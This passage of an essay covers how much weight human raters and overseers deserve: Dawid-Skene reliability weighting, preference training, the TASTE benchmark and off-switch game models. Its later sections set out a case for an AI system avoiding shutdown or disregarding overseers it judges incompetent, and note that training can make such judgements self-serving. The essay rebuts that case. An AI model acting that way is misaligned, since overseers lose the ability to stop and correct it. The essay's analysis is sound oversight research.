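Suppose all three engineers agree on 45 diagnoses, Ana is the odd one out on 13, and Ben and Cara are each the odd one out on 21. To keep the arithmetic short, we also assume that half the diagnoses are good and that each engineer is equally accurate on good and bad ones.

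The first estimate of each person's accuracy is how often they agree with the majority vote, which is 87% for Ana and 79% each for Ben and Cara. When Ana disagrees with both of them, the odds that she is right are 0.87/0.13 to (0.79/0.21)², or 6.7 to 14.2, which is a 32% chance. Recalculating everyone's accuracy with these probabilities raises her chance to 41%. Repeating the calculation raises it above 50% in the seventh round, and it settles at 62%, with Ana's accuracy at 90% and the others' at 70%.

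| Odd one out | Diagnoses | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| Ana | 13 | 68% | 38% |
| Ben | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| Cara | 21 | 87% | 90% |

The method gives Ana's diagnoses more weight than Ben's and Cara's combined because of how often the three agree. Ben and Cara each agree with Ana on 66 diagnoses but with each other on only 58, which makes sense if Ana is usually right and the other two often make separate mistakes.

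This works only if the raters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. The developer must also assume the raters do better than chance, because the 100 diagnoses would fit equally well if Ana were right 10% of the time and the others 30%.

The full Dawid-Skene method estimates separate error rates for each true label, so it can allow for a rater who misses bad diagnoses but rarely rejects good ones. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared ways of combining simulated ratings, and Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The gain grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. A simpler rule, which gave raters more weight for agreeing with the consensus, barely helped because experts and mediocre raters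 both agreed with it often enough to reach the maximum weight.

Neither version allows for some items being harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that, like the item response models from exam testing, also estimates how easy each item is:

chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time if the easiness is 0.1.

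### Reliability weights in preference training

Preference training has people compare two replies and makes the model more likely to give replies like the one they preferred. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that common methods treat a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. They used Dawid-Skene to estimate how reliable the raters were in two public sets of comparisons, then trained two small open-weight models with more weight on the comparisons where reliable raters agreed. If five raters are equally reliable, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote 0.51.

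This raised 32 of the 36 reported benchmark scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. For example, with the widely used method of direct preference optimisation, Llama 3 8B's win rate against an older OpenAI model on difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the comparisons on which raters said they were least confident raised it only to 45.2%. So the pattern of agreement between raters was more useful here than their stated confidence.

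The method has trouble scoring people who have rated very little. Most raters in the larger group had an estimated reliability between 0.5 and 0.8, and the scores below 0.4 came mainly from people with few ratings. Shrinking those people's scores towards the average would be fairer than treating them as bad raters. The other dataset didn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list in place of the rater's identity.

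*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison by the probability, from 0 to 1, that its label matches the true preference. At a weight of 1, training uses the label as given. At 0.5 it ignores the label, and below 0.5 it treats the label as evidence for the other reply. That is the right way to treat someone who is reliably wrong, but a weight on the wrong side of 0.5 would train the model toward the wrong reply.

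### The rater who alone sees a flaw

Suppose one diagnosis in ten has a dangerous flaw that only Ana can recognise. She marks one of these flawed diagnoses bad, and four other engineers mark it good. If Ana is right 99% of the time overall and each of the others 80%, the method gives odds of 4⁴ to 99, or 256 to 99, that the diagnosis is good, which is a 72% chance. If nine other engineers marked it good instead of four, the odds would be more than 2,600 to 1.

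The calculation goes wrong because it treats the others' mistakes as independent, when they all missed the flaw for the same reason. The method then records Ana's correct warning as an error, which lowers her estimated accuracy and gives her next warning less weight. Consensus scoring penalises private knowledge in the same way.

Dropping disputed comparisons can also remove such warnings. Huang and colleagues' method raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from about 12% to about 30% in both of the datasets they used, and they left ties out of the training. Many of these ties were probably close calls or careless ratings. But the benchmarks measured the general quality of the models' replies, so the results can't show how many correct objections were also dropped.

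*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests judging raters by how consistent they are with themselves. The developer could show Ana the same diagnosis again weeks later, reword the question, or change the order of the replies. If she marks the flaw every time, her ratings keep their weight even though nobody agrees with her, while ratings from someone clicking at random lose theirs. However, consistency doesn't show that a rater is right, since an engineer who blames the bearing every time is also consistent.

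The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the group. It can plant diagnoses with known subtle flaws among the ordinary ones as test questions. It can also ask lone dissenters for their reasons, show those reasons to the others, and open some of the pumps to check the diagnoses. In the example with three engineers, the majority is wrong on about 13 of the 100 diagnoses. Opening only the 13 pumps on which Ana disagreed with both colleagues would catch about eight of those errors.

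### Research judgement that models lack

The weight human judgement deserves also depends on how good the AI system is at the same task. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this in *TASTE* for the task of choosing between AI safety research proposals. This is a hard case for oversight because nobody can quickly check which proposal is better.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety took part in the study. Four of them scored each of 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

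Scores from researchers outside that person's discussion pair favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. Nearly all the others, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as chance, although those two were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5 also did much better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On those pairs, Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. At least part of the gap may therefore come from a bias that developers can fix.

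The 77% measures agreement between people, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The researchers also didn't agree much with each other. The table shows how often other researchers shared a person's preference between two proposals for the same prompt.

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
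| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion in pairs didn't increase agreement overall, but it made strong confidence a better sign that others would agree. The comparison was always with people outside the discussion, so persuasion between partners doesn't explain the result. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. Only 65 comparisons involved strong confidence after discussion, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an overseer's strong confidence probably deserves more weight after a colleague has challenged it.

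Models do better on research tasks with measurable results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight AI research problems, while a separate AI agent did the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts, using computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models given the literature up to 2025 matched the broad directions that researchers took in 2026 but did much worse on concrete approaches. Giving human input the same weight throughout a research project would therefore give it too little weight in some parts and too much in others.

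### The off-switch game

Now suppose an AI system controls the pump directly, and the engineer can switch the system off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine in this position would do better by leaving the switch alone. In their model, a robot considers an action without knowing its value to the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it.

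If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the human's decision reveals which it is. This depends on the human stopping the robot for a reason. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

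Suppose restarting the pump is worth 4 if the bearing is sound and −6 if it is failing, and the AI system puts the chance that it is sound at 70%. Restarting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6, or 1.0 on average. Waiting for an engineer who is never wrong is worth 0.7 × 4, or 2.8. If the engineer is right 80% of the time, whether or not the bearing is sound, waiting is worth 1.88, which is still better than restarting at once.

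| AI system's estimate that the bearing is sound | Value of restarting at once | Value of waiting for an engineer who is right 80% of the time | Accuracy at which waiting breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.88 | 61% |
| 95% | 3.50 | 2.98 | 93% |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.16 | 98.5% |

The more certain a machine is about what to do, the more accurate a human must be for deferring to them to be worthwhile. A completely certain machine would gain nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and would do worse if the human ever erred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

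For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, they derive a general formula:

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the value the robot expects from the action, and σ² is the variance of its belief about that value. The human's sensitivity, s, is how quickly the chance of permission rises, on average, as the action gets better, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty and greater sensitivity both favour waiting, while frequent overruling counts against waiting when the robot already expects a large benefit or harm.

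The harm here comes from the machine's overconfidence. If the true chance of a sound bearing is 70% but the system calculates 99%, it will restart the pump without asking. It expects to gain 0.74 but actually loses 0.88. Too little confidence is also a problem, since a machine that can't tell which actions are worth proposing isn't much use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a step in which the human first communicates a preference. It finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will still leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

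### Missing considerations and private information

A machine can be uncertain about what a human wants and still have the wrong model of that human. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) compares a robot that obeys every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the human wants and then decides whether to obey. With a perfect model, the second robot can always do better, because it can recognise orders the human gave by mistake.

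A control system can disobey too often if its model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose the engineer keeps ordering the pump to run at half speed because the neighbours complain about the noise, but the system models only output and wear. It will mistake the orders for errors and disobey them. If its model instead includes extra considerations that don't matter, the system is more obedient than it should be, but it still does better than one that obeys blindly. The paper therefore favours more complex models, which err on the side of obedience.

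It also proposes a warning sign that a robot's model is probably missing something. A robot that fits its model to the human's orders in the standard way should obey the first order nearly every time, so if it is inclined to reject that order, it should become more obedient. For the pump, if the engineer's orders conflicted with the system's model early on, that would be a reason to doubt the model before doubting the engineer.

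The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and gives each side private information. It shows that getting the best result for both sometimes requires an AI system to avoid being switched off, even when the human is perfectly rational. In a small example, the control system sees a vibration sensor, the engineer hears the pump, and the four combinations are equally likely. The numbers are the value of a restart.

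| | Engineer hears normal running | Engineer hears grinding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor reading is clean | 5 | 1 |
| Sensor reading is poor | 3 | −5 |

If the system always asks and can't share its reading, an engineer who hears grinding should refuse, because the restart is worth −2 on average. The pair then earns 2.0 per decision. They earn 2.25 if the system restarts the pump without asking whenever the reading is clean, and asks only when it is poor. An engineer who is asked then knows the reading is poor, and can stop the restart if they hear grinding.

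Letting the system show the engineer its reading would also earn 2.25, with the engineer in control throughout. But the paper finds that limited communication doesn't always help in this way, and can even lead the AI system to defer less, although better communication never lowers the expected payoff.

### Weight on a claim and authority to stop

All these models treat a stop order as evidence about whether the action is good, but it is also a decision by someone with the authority to make it. An AI system can estimate a 5% chance that a stop is necessary, stop anyway, and tell the engineer why it disagrees. The engineer's track record should affect that estimate, but it doesn't have to affect whether the system stops.

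The case for letting a system disregard overseers it judges incompetent is that obeying them can lead to worse outcomes. In the middle row of the off-switch table, waiting for the engineer loses about 0.5 per decision, and this loss accumulates over thousands of decisions. People also give orders when they are tired, misinformed or overconfident. A system that obeys despite good evidence of this wastes that evidence, as an assistant does when it agrees with a user it has good reason to think is wrong.

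The main objection is that the system's estimate of the overseer may be wrong, and is most likely to be wrong in the situations oversight exists for. A control system with a faulty sensor or a badly trained goal will treat an engineer's correct objections as errors, and if it scores the engineer against its own judgments, each correct objection lowers the engineer's score. The estimate can also be self-serving, because a system rewarded in training for finishing tasks will score better if it rates the people who interrupt it as incompetent.

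Suppose 99 in 100 control systems are sound and gain 0.52 per decision by ignoring the engineer. The other has a fault it can't detect, so it calculates the same 95% as the rest. Ignoring the engineer is then worse overall if the average loss from doing so in the faulty system is more than about 51. An injured worker would be a loss that large on this scale, though a wrecked pump might not be.

Supporters of the off-switch approach can reply that a well-designed system would factor in the 1% chance of being broken, and the harm that could result, and conclude that deferring was better. This is true, and it is a good reason to build systems that represent their own uncertainty accurately. But the fault may be in the part that calculates the uncertainty. A system can't assign a probability to a consideration that is missing from its model, so the people who rely on the switch need it to work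 even when the system is confidently wrong.

The parents and the manufacturer can decide in advance to give the switch to a remote operator instead of the toddler, so this example doesn't require the machine to judge its overseer. Similarly, a plant can require training before anyone may stop the pump, and have the control system check identity rather than competence. People then decide who is fit to oversee the system, and they can correct that decision if it turns out badly. This doesn't help if the authorised people are reckless or malicious, but a second overseer who can review their orders protects against that better than the machine's judgement of them would.

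A person can have the authority to stop a system without having the authority to make it do whatever they want. A control system can accept every order to shut down and still refuse an order to run a pump with its guard off. Stopping can also cause harm, since a cooling pump that halts abruptly can damage whatever it cools. Operators should work out beforehand what a safe stop involves, so that the system doesn't have to assess an engineer's judgement in an emergency.

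The same division applies to ratings. When a developer gives some raters less weight, people can inspect the weights, test them against outside evidence and restore the weight of a rater who turns out to have been right. If the model set the weights itself, it could discount the people whose corrections it most needed. The model can still use its estimates of people's reliability to ask for a second opinion, or to direct limited review time to the decisions with the most boundary regret, as long as a low estimate never cancels an order to stop.
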